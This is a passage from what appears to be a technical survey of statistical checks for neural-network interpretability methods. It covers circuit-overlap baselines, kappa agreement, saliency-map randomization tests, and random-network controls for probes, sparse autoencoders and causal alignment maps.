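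Sometimes different cases deserve the same explanation. For example, every sentence in the indirect object task should lead to roughly the same circuit, so a case that should get a different explanation has to come from another task. For such situations, Schuster and Boge offer a weaker condition, which only requires that dissimilar cases rarely receive similar explanations.

They hold that each method must pass the second criterion before anyone compares methods, because unchecked methods could agree by chance or through a shared error. This is persuasive for a method that gives the same answer in every case, since its agreement with other methods provides no evidence, but less so for a method that is merely noisy. In the previous section's arithmetic, three mediocre methods with independent errors gave good evidence together.

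An explanation can pass both criteria and still be wrong, because methods that share a badly chosen set of replacement sentences could meet every condition above. Schuster and Boge acknowledge that the studies they cite show only that failing a criterion damages trust. How strongly passing predicts a correct explanation still has to be measured on benchmarks where the correct explanation is known. Schuster and Boge also let the tolerances depend on context, and any two methods agree if ε is large enough. One safeguard is to fix the tolerances in advance, as Mahale did before measuring how often a change of analysis reversed the resulting claim.

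### Overlap between circuits

For circuits, the usual choice of d is one minus the Jaccard overlap:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 50, their union has 150 edges and their Jaccard similarity J is 0.33, which sounds worse than "they share half their edges". Unequal sizes lower J further. If a 100-edge circuit lies inside a 1,000-edge circuit, J is only 0.1, so it helps to also report the fraction of the smaller circuit's edges that the larger one contains.

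The chance level depends on the size of the graph. If each circuit is a random draw of k edges from N, the expected number of shared edges is k²/N, and the overlap is about

k / (2N − k)

Two random 200-edge circuits in GPT-2 small, where N is 32,491, would share 1.2 edges on average, an overlap of 0.003. The circuits in Mahale's study had a mean overlap of 0.14, about 45 times chance for their median size. But in the tiny four-layer transformers that Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained, circuits of a few dozen edges would overlap by 0.14 by chance alone.

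Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for two subgraphs that could each do the indirect object task, penalizing shared edges. They found subgraphs of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each correct on every test example. The two share 96 edges, an overlap of 0.041, which Chen and colleagues describe as close to chance. Random subgraphs of these sizes would share about 46 edges, an overlap of 0.019. The pair therefore shares about twice as many edges as expected by chance, despite the penalty, though the excess is only about 50 edges.

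A comparison also needs a ceiling, which is the agreement found when one analysis is repeated on fresh data. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found on words from different frequency ranges overlapped by 0.366, while circuits found on fresh samples from the same range overlapped by only 0.385. Most of the apparent difference between rare and common words was therefore ordinary variation in the search.

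### Matching latents and comparing rankings

Comparing sparse autoencoders takes the extra step of matching their latents, because latent 12 in one dictionary has no special relation to latent 12 in another. A researcher compares the directions u and v of two latents by cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The simplest procedure pairs each latent with its best match in the other dictionary. A stricter one allows each latent only one partner and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity.

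Best matching and one-to-one assignment can give very different results. Suppose the first dictionary has two latents, A and B. A has similarities of 0.95 and 0.10 to the second dictionary's two latents, and B has similarities of 0.90 and 0.20. A and B have the same best match, and their average similarity to it is 0.93. Under one-to-one assignment, B is paired with the other latent at 0.20, and the average drops to 0.58. Best matching tests whether each direction has a counterpart in the other dictionary, while one-to-one assignment also penalises a dictionary that has split one direction into several near-copies.

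In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero. The best match for a given direction among 24,576 random ones, a common dictionary size for such activations, has a similarity of about 0.15. The baseline for trained dictionaries is higher, because activations vary much more along some directions than others and any two dictionaries trained on them will be biased towards those directions. Scores near 0.3 are therefore weak evidence of agreement without a control fitted to the same activations.

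Attribution methods give each component or word a score, and the scales of different methods are not comparable, so researchers usually compare rankings. Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ r² / (n(n² − 1))

where r is the difference between an item's two ranks and n the number of items. It is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones, with a typical chance deviation of 1/√(n − 1). That is 0.08 for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small but 0.33 for the words of a ten-word sentence, where a correlation of 0.4 means very little.

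Most heads have almost no effect on a given task, so their order is mostly noise, which can hide agreement about the few that matter. An alternative is to count how many heads the top j of each ranking have in common and divide by j. Two random top-ten lists of 144 heads would share 0.7 heads on average. *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025), which compares the answers of language models across languages, combines these overlaps across values of j, giving less weight to larger j. In its worked example, two raters who agree on the first choice but not the second get a score of 0.88.

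### Agreement input by input

Researchers can also compare two circuits' behavior by running both on the same inputs and counting how often both are right or both are wrong. This count is misleading on its own because two accurate circuits will agree on most inputs even if they work differently inside. If each circuit is right on 60% of inputs and their errors are unrelated, both are right on 36% and both wrong on 16%, so they agree on 52%. With errors still unrelated, they agree on 82% of inputs at 90% accuracy and on over 90% at 95% accuracy.

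Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected from the two accuracies. Kappa is 1 when the two circuits fail on exactly the same inputs and 0 when their errors coincide as often as expected by chance. If the circuits with 60% accuracy agreed on 76% of inputs, kappa would be 0.24/0.48, or 0.5. *HumanVQA* (2026), which compares AI models with people on questions about images, also estimates chance agreement by simulating 100 responders with each model's accuracy and randomly placed errors.

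Correcting for chance agreement can change the conclusion. Mahale's circuits agreed on 60% of inputs, but kappa was only 0.015. They were right about equally often, but on unrelated sets of sentences, so Mahale concluded that they were not interchangeable. In all but the smallest Pythia model, Bayat Makou and colleagues found agreement of 78–93%, with kappa near zero for circuits from the same frequency range. They still concluded that the circuits carry out the same computation, because the circuits' accuracy, which reflects how many inputs they get wrong but not which ones, carried over to new data.

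Kappa is unreliable when errors are scarce. With 225 test inputs, the number in the Pythia study, two circuits at 95% accuracy make about 11 errors each, and one more shared error raises kappa by 0.09. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) points out that unequal accuracy also limits how high kappa can go. If one circuit is right on 90% of inputs and the other on 60%, they can agree on at most 70%, and kappa cannot exceed 0.29 even if the better circuit fails only where the worse one does.

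## Checking that saliency maps depend on the model

Schuster and Boge's second criterion, applied to whole models, requires a method to give different explanations for networks that work differently. The simplest check is to compare the method's explanations for a trained network and one with random weights. The random network has learned nothing, so if both explanations are the same, they cannot be about anything the trained network learned.

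Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced this test for saliency maps of image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Visual appeal had often guided the design of such maps, but they showed that it proves little. They compared several maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp changes in brightness. The edge detector uses no network, yet its output closely resembled some of the maps.

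### The procedure

The researcher computes a map for an image from the trained network, changes the network in one of four ways, and computes the map for the same image again:

1. Replace all the weights with random numbers.
2. Replace the weights cumulatively, starting with the layer nearest the output and working down to the input, with a new map after each step. Adebayo and colleagues called this cascading randomization.
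3. Replace the weights of one layer at a time and leave the others as trained, which shows which layers the map depends on.
4. Shuffle the labels of the training images and train a new network of the same design on them.

In the fourth version, Adebayo and colleagues trained each network until it gave the shuffled labels for more than 95% of its training images. The network could only do this by memorizing each image's label, and it did no better than guessing on new images. If a network trained on shuffled diagnoses produced the same map of a CT scan as one trained on the real diagnoses, the map could not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

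Adebayo and colleagues then used four measures to compare the maps. The first two were Spearman's rank correlations between the pixel scores, one with the signs and one with absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the means, variances and covariance of two maps patch by patch. The fourth correlates the two maps' histograms of gradients, which record the directions of the edges in each small cell of a map. As a baseline, they compared random noise with maps for 50 photographs, and the average scores on all four measures were within 0.005 of zero.

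### Which methods passed

Adebayo and colleagues tested Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, by randomizing its weights in 17 steps. They also tested a convolutional network and a multilayer perceptron on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. On MNIST, the convolutional network was 99.2% accurate and the perceptron was 98.7% accurate.

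| Method | How it computes the map | Result when the weights are random |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Rate at which the class score changes with each pixel | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Feature maps of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their average gradients | Map changes |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero at each ReLU on the way back | Map stays the same |
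| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Map stays the same |
| Gradient × input | Gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | Outlines remain, signs change |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients averaged on a path from a blank image, multiplied by the pixel's difference from blank | Outlines remain, signs change |

A ReLU is a common network component that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The two guided methods gave unchanged maps for every network and dataset. Adebayo and colleagues found the same problem in a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays. The guided backpropagation maps were virtually indistinguishable whether the weights were trained or completely random.

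For gradient × input and integrated gradients, the result depended on how similarity was measured. On Inception v3, the signed rank correlation with the original maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. But a bird in one photograph was still recognisable in the maps after several more randomisation steps, and the other three measures also showed that the maps still resembled the originals.

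Shuffling the labels gave similar results. The gradient maps changed substantially, as did those of SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. GradCAM's maps became more disconnected. The guided backpropagation maps changed visibly but still assigned positive relevance to most of the digit, so someone who saw only these maps could have taken them for sensible explanations.

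### How the image gets into the map

Multiplying gradients by the input copies part of the image into the saliency map. Suppose a digit covers a fifth of an MNIST picture and the background is exactly zero. If we multiply the picture by two unrelated sets of random gradients, both products are zero on the background. When we ignore the signs, both rank every digit pixel above every background pixel, and their rank correlation is about 0.98. When we keep the signs, about half of the digit pixels move to the bottom of each ranking at random, and the correlation is about zero. The absolute scores show where the digit is, which is already visible in the picture, and the gradients' contribution is in the signs.

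Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, tested this by removing the multiplication from integrated gradients. When they randomized an Inception network, removing the multiplication roughly halved the SSIM between the old and new maps. When they repeated the test on BERT, a language model, classifying the sentiment of sentences, the median similarity was close to zero with or without the multiplication. Text models represent each word as a list of numbers, and researchers add up the scores for those numbers to get one score per word, so positive and negative scores tend to cancel. A method that fails this check on images may therefore pass it on text.

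Edges can appear in a map even without the multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues worked this out for a network that slides one 3×3 filter w over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient of the output l with respect to the pixel in row i and column j is

∂l/∂x_ij = Σ a_(i+k, j+m) w_km

where k and m run from −1 to 1, and a is 1 at positions where the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform part of the image, the nine values of a around every pixel are the same, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge, some of the values differ and the gradient changes. The edges therefore show up in the map when the filter's weights are random.

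Adebayo and colleagues cite a mathematical analysis by Nie, Zhang and Patel, who found that guided backpropagation partly recovers the input image and, under certain conditions, does so even with random weights. Because the resulting map shows the object, a viewer who expects the network to rely on the object takes the map as confirmation.

Randomizing a network's weights leaves its architecture intact. Convolutional layers compare neighbouring pixels whatever their weights, and this alone lets a random network process images fairly well. A saliency map that changes little after randomization may therefore still contain some information about the architecture. Adebayo and colleagues would allow such a map only for tasks where that information is enough.

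### When both networks deserve the same map

A network that reads MNIST digits should depend on the digit, since there is nothing else in the picture. A random network will also respond mainly to the digit, for the same reason. The two maps may then agree because both are correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that this possibility confounds the original experiments. The task determines what the trained network learns, but it also determines which images the researcher uses for the test. To separate the two influences, they wrote the effect of training on the map for an image x as

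Λ(x) = Σ_t [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)] P(t | x)

Here S is the saliency map, M_t is a network trained on task t, and M′ is a random network. Adebayo and colleagues had included only natural tasks, such as naming the digit, in the sum. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks for which a trained and a random network should depend on different parts of the image.

In one experiment, researchers deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. For the same intact digit, guided backpropagation now produced clearly different maps from the trained network and from one with random weights. In another experiment, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to identify which shape, if any, had been added, and another to name the digit. Both networks reached 99% accuracy, and guided backpropagation highlighted the added shape for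 the first network and the digit for the second.

Yona and Greenfeld also placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, with a label that depended on only one of them. For a network fine-tuned to 77% accuracy on such pairs, the guided backpropagation map highlighted only the espresso, while for a random network it highlighted both. The plain gradient did equally well on these tasks, so they saw no reason in the test to prefer it to guided backpropagation.

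These results refute the broad claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the weights. The evidence consists of example maps rather than similarity scores, but the maps differ in ways that match the design of each task. On the bone X-rays, however, the map did not show whether the network had been trained at all, and the method's success on espressos and baboons does not help a radiologist who has to rely on it. Yona and Greenfeld narrowed the failure from the method as a whole to its use on a certain kind of image.

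How much a saliency map changes after randomization also depends on the network. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested four methods on three networks that locate objects in photographs. They used 15 images and scored the visible changes in the maps after randomization. All four methods scored 7 points with EfficientDet-D0, but with Faster R-CNN both versions of integrated gradients scored 5 and both versions of guided backpropagation scored only 1. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so on that network the method behaves much like the plain gradient.

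### How much a partly random network has changed

The randomization test also conflicts with other ways of judging saliency maps. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, tested faithfulness, meaning whether a map identifies regions whose loss hurts the prediction. They replaced the 30 regions that a map scored highest, one after another, with blurred copies and measured how far the network's prediction fell. On 1,000 ImageNet images, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, despite doing badly under randomization. LRP passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs of each neuron in proportion to their contributions. Blurring creates unnatural images, and Binder and colleagues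 accept that the results depend on the replacement.

Part of their explanation is that cascading randomization leaves much of the network intact. The network can be written as g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower part, which is still trained, and g is the upper part, which is now random. If φ does not respond to the surface of a lake in a photograph, the output cannot depend on that surface, whatever g is. A faithful map will therefore leave the lake blank both before and after the randomization, which makes the two maps similar.

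Large activations in φ also tend to remain influential. Binder and colleagues calculated the probability that a group of small activations outweighs a group of large ones when both are multiplied by random weights. The probability is about 3% if the groups have the same number of activations, the large activations are ten times the small ones, and the large group's total contribution is positive. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past its weights unchanged. In ResNet-34, which has them, the scores of the 1,000 classes remained correlated with the original scores after Binder and colleagues randomized the weights of a single layer.

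By Schuster and Boge's criterion, the two networks are too similar to require different explanations. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this matters by also randomizing layers from the input upwards, which destroys the learned features first. In both orders, the first step reduced the accuracy of two ImageNet networks to chance. But similarity between the maps fell faster when randomization started at the input, and the guided backpropagation maps, which had seemed almost unaffected in the original order, changed much more. The order had little effect on how the methods ranked.

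Whether a map should change when only the top layers are randomized depends on its purpose. A map meant to show where the network responds strongly may rightly stay the same, but one meant to explain why the network chose "junco" over other birds should change, because the network can no longer recognise a junco. This dispute does not arise when all the weights are randomized, because no trained layers remain. Binder and colleagues' point about trained lower layers therefore cannot be used to defend the guided backpropagation maps of the X-rays, which came from a network with completely random weights.

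### Measures that favour noise

Binder and colleagues found a further problem in the SSIM. For a patch in maps A and B, with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_AB, it is

(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants. In this test a low score counts as good. Two maps of unrelated noise have an expected covariance of zero, which makes the second factor very small. Binder and colleagues proved that, among maps with given means and no negative covariance, maps with zero covariance have the lowest expected score. Meaningless noise therefore gets close to the best possible result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so their good scores may partly come from the noise instead of from what the network learned.

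Hedström and colleagues proposed two revisions. The smooth version of the test averages the maps over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them. This made gradient-based methods look worse and hardly affected guided backpropagation, as expected if noise had been improving the gradient-based methods' scores. But the largest gap between methods narrowed only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on another. By this estimate, noise accounts for a small part of the original differences.

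The efficient version drops the comparison between maps. It uses the entropy ξ of a map's scores, a measure of how evenly they spread over 100 bins, and calculates the relative rise when all the weights are random:

q = (ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained)

The entropy measure is based on the idea that a random network should produce a more disorderly map. Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad on this measure. However, entropy depends only on which scores occur, not where they appear in the image, so two maps that highlight entirely different regions can have the same entropy. Hedström and colleagues included maps of pure noise as a control, and in some settings GradCAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP ranked below them.

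Hedström and colleagues compared the tests by scoring, from 0 to 1, how well each one stayed stable under small disturbances and reacted to large ones. In all 16 combinations of network, dataset and group of methods, one of the two revised tests scored highest, but no test scored above 0.74, and many of the differences were within the margin of error. Every saliency method they examined changed to some degree under randomization. Binder and colleagues had concluded that the original test should serve only as a yes-or-no check, because it can reveal that a map does not depend on the weights, but a larger response does not mean a better explanation. Hedström and colleagues kept graded scores in their revised tests, but advised researchers to combine them with other measures of quality because no single measure is enough.

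### Recent use on transformers

The check is now routine. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it among the standard metrics of fidelity. Researchers have also carried it over to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. The choice of measure is still a problem there. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compares 28 maps per method before and after full randomization:

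| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| qZACH-ViT's built-in map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

Attention rollout combines the attention patterns of all the layers, and RISE hides random parts of the image and records the effect on the output. The RISE maps hardly changed by cosine similarity, but their most important regions overlapped no more than the 10% expected by chance. Smooth maps produce this discrepancy. If every score in two maps lies between 0.9 and 1.1, their cosine similarity will usually exceed 0.99 even if the maps are unrelated. The ranking of the methods also depends on the measure. Integrated gradients changed most by cosine similarity but kept about twice the chance level of overlap.

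*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports a clearer failure on ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer. After full randomization, the maps from one form of LRP still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals. The paper also measures how differently relevance travels through the two networks during the backward calculation that produces the maps. By that measure, the calculation had changed about as much as it could. It contained information about the weights, but much of that information was lost when the method reduced the result to one score per pixel. This helps to explain the result, but it still counts as a failure because the user sees only the map.

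*GNN-VIEW* (2026), a paper on weather forecasting, is a good example for current practice. It randomized all the weights of a forecasting network at once, with five random seeds, and compared the trained network's maps with those of the random networks. It also compared the random networks' maps with each other and with the input. The similarity between the random networks' maps shows how much agreement the architecture and the input produce without any learning, and the comparison with the input shows whether a method is copying it.

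### What a fail and a pass license

Failing this check is strong evidence against using a method when the answer must depend on what the network learned, such as when a hospital wants to know whether a classifier has picked up a spurious cue. The researcher should first rule out the similarity measure as the cause of the failure. With Faster R-CNN, for instance, a checkerboard pattern in the guided backpropagation maps raised the SSIM, even though the pattern had shifted across the image. A map can also fail while marking the right pixels, because a trained and a random network may both depend on the only object in the picture. On such images, the map provides no evidence about the training.

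Passing a randomization test shows only that the map is sensitive to the model's weights. A program could use the weights to seed a random-number generator and output noise. Its maps would change completely with any change to the network, so it would do extremely well on the original test, but the maps would explain nothing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for reporting attributions, treats the randomization checks as necessary but not sufficient. Methods that pass can also contradict one another. Probes and sparse autoencoders need their own random controls.

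Saliency maps that depend more on a model's weights are not reliably more accurate. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compared five methods on 11 image classifiers, including two vision transformers, using images in which annotators had marked the relevant region. Pretraining a network on a large dataset typically made its maps depend more on the learned weights but did not consistently make them match the marked regions better.

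## Random controls for probes, sparse autoencoders and causal alignments

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found regions of its brain whose signals appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The standard analysis of the time tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that tools for interpreting neural networks produce similar artefacts.

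As a control, they used a copy of the language model BERT with completely random weights. They ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it, averaged the activations over each sentence, and trained a simple probe to tell positive sentences from negative ones. The probe did better than chance on held-out sentences, although the network had learned nothing about films or language.

Chance alone probably doesn't explain this result. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so the average over a sentence contains information about which words the sentence uses. The probe can then learn that the vector for "awful" goes with negative reviews.

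### Testing a finding against random networks

Méloux and colleagues propose a test that works for any method whose result has a score:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record the score, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness.
2. Make B random versions of the network with the same architecture.
3. Apply the whole method again to each random network, which means training a new probe or searching for a new circuit, and record the scores.
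4. Count the random networks that score at least as high as the trained one. If there are k of them, the p-value is (1 + k) / (B + 1).

Adding 1 to both numbers keeps the rate of false positives at or below the chosen threshold. Méloux and colleagues used 20 random networks, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or 0.048. The trained network had to beat all 20 to pass at the 5% level. If even one random network had done as well, the p-value would have been 0.095.

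They first repeated the sentiment experiment with 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than random guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks. The probe's accuracy was therefore poor evidence that BERT represents sentiment. BERT may still represent it, since the gap between the trained and random networks widened in the later layers, and a test with only 20 random networks can easily miss a real difference. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks.

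For a third task, they trained probes on Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. They kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, and randomized only the layers above them. The embeddings alone already contained some information about location. In the final layers, probes on the trained network did clearly better than probes on the randomized ones, so the trained layers had added information about location. Méloux and colleagues regard passing such tests as a very low bar.

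### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder has no labels to predict, so researchers often judge it by how well a language model can explain its latents. One language model reads the passages on which a latent is most active and writes a description. A second model uses the description to judge where the latent is active in other passages, and its accuracy gives the score. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether this score depends on what the transformer has learned.

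They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three random versions of each. The first was the model before training. In the second, they replaced every weight matrix with noise of the same mean and variance. In the third, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings. They also included a control in which each token received a new random vector every time it occurred.

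In the largest model, the interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures were also more similar between the trained and random versions than between either and the control. In the smallest model, the random versions had lower interpretability scores, so the problem may be worse in larger models, which interest researchers most.

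The latents differed more than their scores. In a model with random layers and trained embeddings, one latent responded to the word "small". This latent is easy to describe, but the network can produce it just by passing on the word's identity. In layer 20 of the trained model, a latent responded to parts of surnames, such as Dunham and Jolie. Heap and colleagues measured this difference with the entropy of each latent's activity over tokens, which is low if the latent responds to only one token. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained model but stayed low in the random ones. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and were still easy to explain.

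A short calculation shows how a random network can preserve such structure. Suppose that the input x is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but z has not, so the result is still a sparse sum. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random nonlinear layers make activations sparser than their inputs. They left open which effect matters more in transformers.

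The autoencoders may therefore have described the random networks correctly, much as Yona and Greenfeld argued for saliency maps. But the experiment undermines using a high average score as evidence that a network learned the features.

### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. Their main experiments used layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. The table gives average scores over three seeds for BatchTopK, a variant of the top-k autoencoder, with about 160 latents active at a time.

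| Version | What stays random | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Nothing | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Decoder directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | All decoder directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | All encoder directions, though training still sets the thresholds and the decoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

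Explained variance measures reconstruction quality, and a perfect score is 1. Probing measures how accurately a single latent predicts a concept such as a person's profession, and guessing would score 0.5. In causal editing, a researcher copies selected latent values from one city, such as Tokyo, to another, such as Paris. The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language, and the score averages success on the two.

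Interpretability scores were also close. Descriptions of latents predicted their activity with an accuracy of 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that their baselines match trained autoencoders is true only if we choose the best baseline separately for each metric. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing and the soft-frozen one on editing. They made 30 comparisons per metric across two types of autoencoder, two models and three layers. The trained version was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, 21 on probing and 20 on editing. Training the frozen parts usually helps, though often very little. At layer 19 of Gemma, for instance, every BatchTopK version scored between 0.49 and 0.52 on editing.

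The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the starting one. Nearly all directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space are close to perpendicular to the starting direction, so training can turn each latent a long way towards a real feature. A stricter limit of 0.95 reduces the reachable similarity to about 0.31. Korznikov and colleagues found that the editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681 under this limit, which is better evidence for their argument than the original baseline.

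Nobody knows Gemma's features, so random baselines cannot show whether a trained autoencoder has found the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues therefore generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four types of autoencoder and gave each the correct dictionary size and number of active latents.

A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a similarity above 0.8 with it. When all 3,200 features were equally common, top-k recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only 3, yet it explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types explained about 71%. Top-k then recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary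 contains the true features. Unlike real features, the artificial ones occurred independently of each other. Top-k's advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions were again competitive.

### What the benchmarks measure

A broken sparse autoencoder can score well on a benchmark that never uses the broken part. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested this on six benchmarks from SAEBench, the standard suite, with two damaged versions of a published autoencoder for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The first had a shuffled decoder, so each latent was active on the same tokens as before but had another latent's direction. The second was a random projection, with random weights and a threshold that kept the number of active latents the same.

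| Benchmark | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing with five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sparse probing, variant with 113 datasets | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

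The last two benchmarks delete latents and measure the effect on classifiers. In spurious correlation removal, deleting the latents for a misleading cue, such as gender, should stop a classifier from using that cue to predict a person's profession. In targeted probe perturbation, deleting the latents for one profession should damage the classifier for that profession but not the others.

Shuffling the decoder had no effect on the first three scores because those benchmarks use only the encoder. They provide evidence about when a latent is active but not about its direction, so researchers cannot use them to determine whether adding that direction would steer the model. This also helps explain why Korznikov and colleagues' frozen decoder did well on probing, which does not use the decoder's directions.

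The random projection's score of 0.744 on sparse probing is a better baseline than the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the projection still receives the trained model's activations and the benchmark picks the five most useful of its 16,384 latents. By this measure, about two thirds of the original autoencoder's advantage over guessing requires no learned dictionary. The remaining 0.114 can be attributed to training the autoencoder.

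A benchmark can pass both of these tests and still be a poor guide to quality. Scores for spurious correlation removal collapsed for both damaged versions, as they should. But when Chanin used artificial data with known features, a perfect autoencoder scored below 11 of 35 trained ones on this benchmark. Scores for targeted probe perturbation fell during training at some settings. Sparse probing did better on the artificial data, even though it doesn't use the decoder. On tasks involving features that the autoencoders could be expected to learn, sparse probing scores had a rank correlation of between 0.48 and 0.87 with how closely the autoencoders' directions matched the true ones. Trained encoders and decoders presumably improve together, so a test of one gives indirect evidence about the other.

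Repeated runs are needed to confirm small differences between scores. Chanin estimated that a difference of less than 0.035 on probing with one latent is unreliable with only one run per autoencoder. The gap between Korznikov and colleagues' fully trained autoencoder and their version with a frozen decoder was 0.029, below this threshold.

### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

Some researchers start from an algorithm and look for it in the network. For indirect object identification, the algorithm might have a variable for the repeated name. The researchers train an alignment map φ, an invertible function that converts a layer's activations into a new set of numbers, and assign some of those numbers to the variable. They then run the network on two sentences, replace the assigned numbers in the first run with those from the second, convert the result back to activations with the inverse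 of φ, and run the remaining layers. The alignment succeeds on that pair if the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same swap. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the alignment succeeds.

This approach rests on the theory of causal abstraction. Usually φ is linear, as in distributed alignment search, which *Causal Abstraction (2023)* cites as a way to find concepts spread over many neurons. But the theory does not require linearity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if φ is unrestricted, every network can match every algorithm under fairly weak conditions, mainly that different inputs produce different activations and that the layer's activations can lead to every possible output. φ can then work roughly as a lookup table. It identifies the input from the activation, supplies the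 value the algorithm needs, and converts the result into an activation that produces the required answer.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed this in practice. With flexible maps, they reached 100% accuracy on indirect object identification in language models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task.

Sutter and colleagues agree that limiting the map's complexity by requiring φ to be linear removes the problem. However, this requirement assumes that the network encodes its variables linearly, and there is growing evidence that some concepts are encoded in other ways. Too strict a limit could hide a real mechanism, while too loose a limit lets the map perform the computation credited to the network. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to set the limit.

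Fitting the same kind of map to random networks at least shows how much accuracy comes from the map. The map's complexity may also be informative when its accuracy is not. Sutter and colleagues found that as Pythia models train, simpler maps are enough for perfect accuracy. A claim that a trained network implements an algorithm would be more convincing if that network needed a much simpler map than a random network does.

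### Choosing a null

The null is the random case that a researcher compares a finding with. It should remove only the factor claimed to explain the finding, so that it represents the most plausible rival explanation.

| Claim | Suitable null | What may still be wrong if the finding beats it |
|---|---|---|
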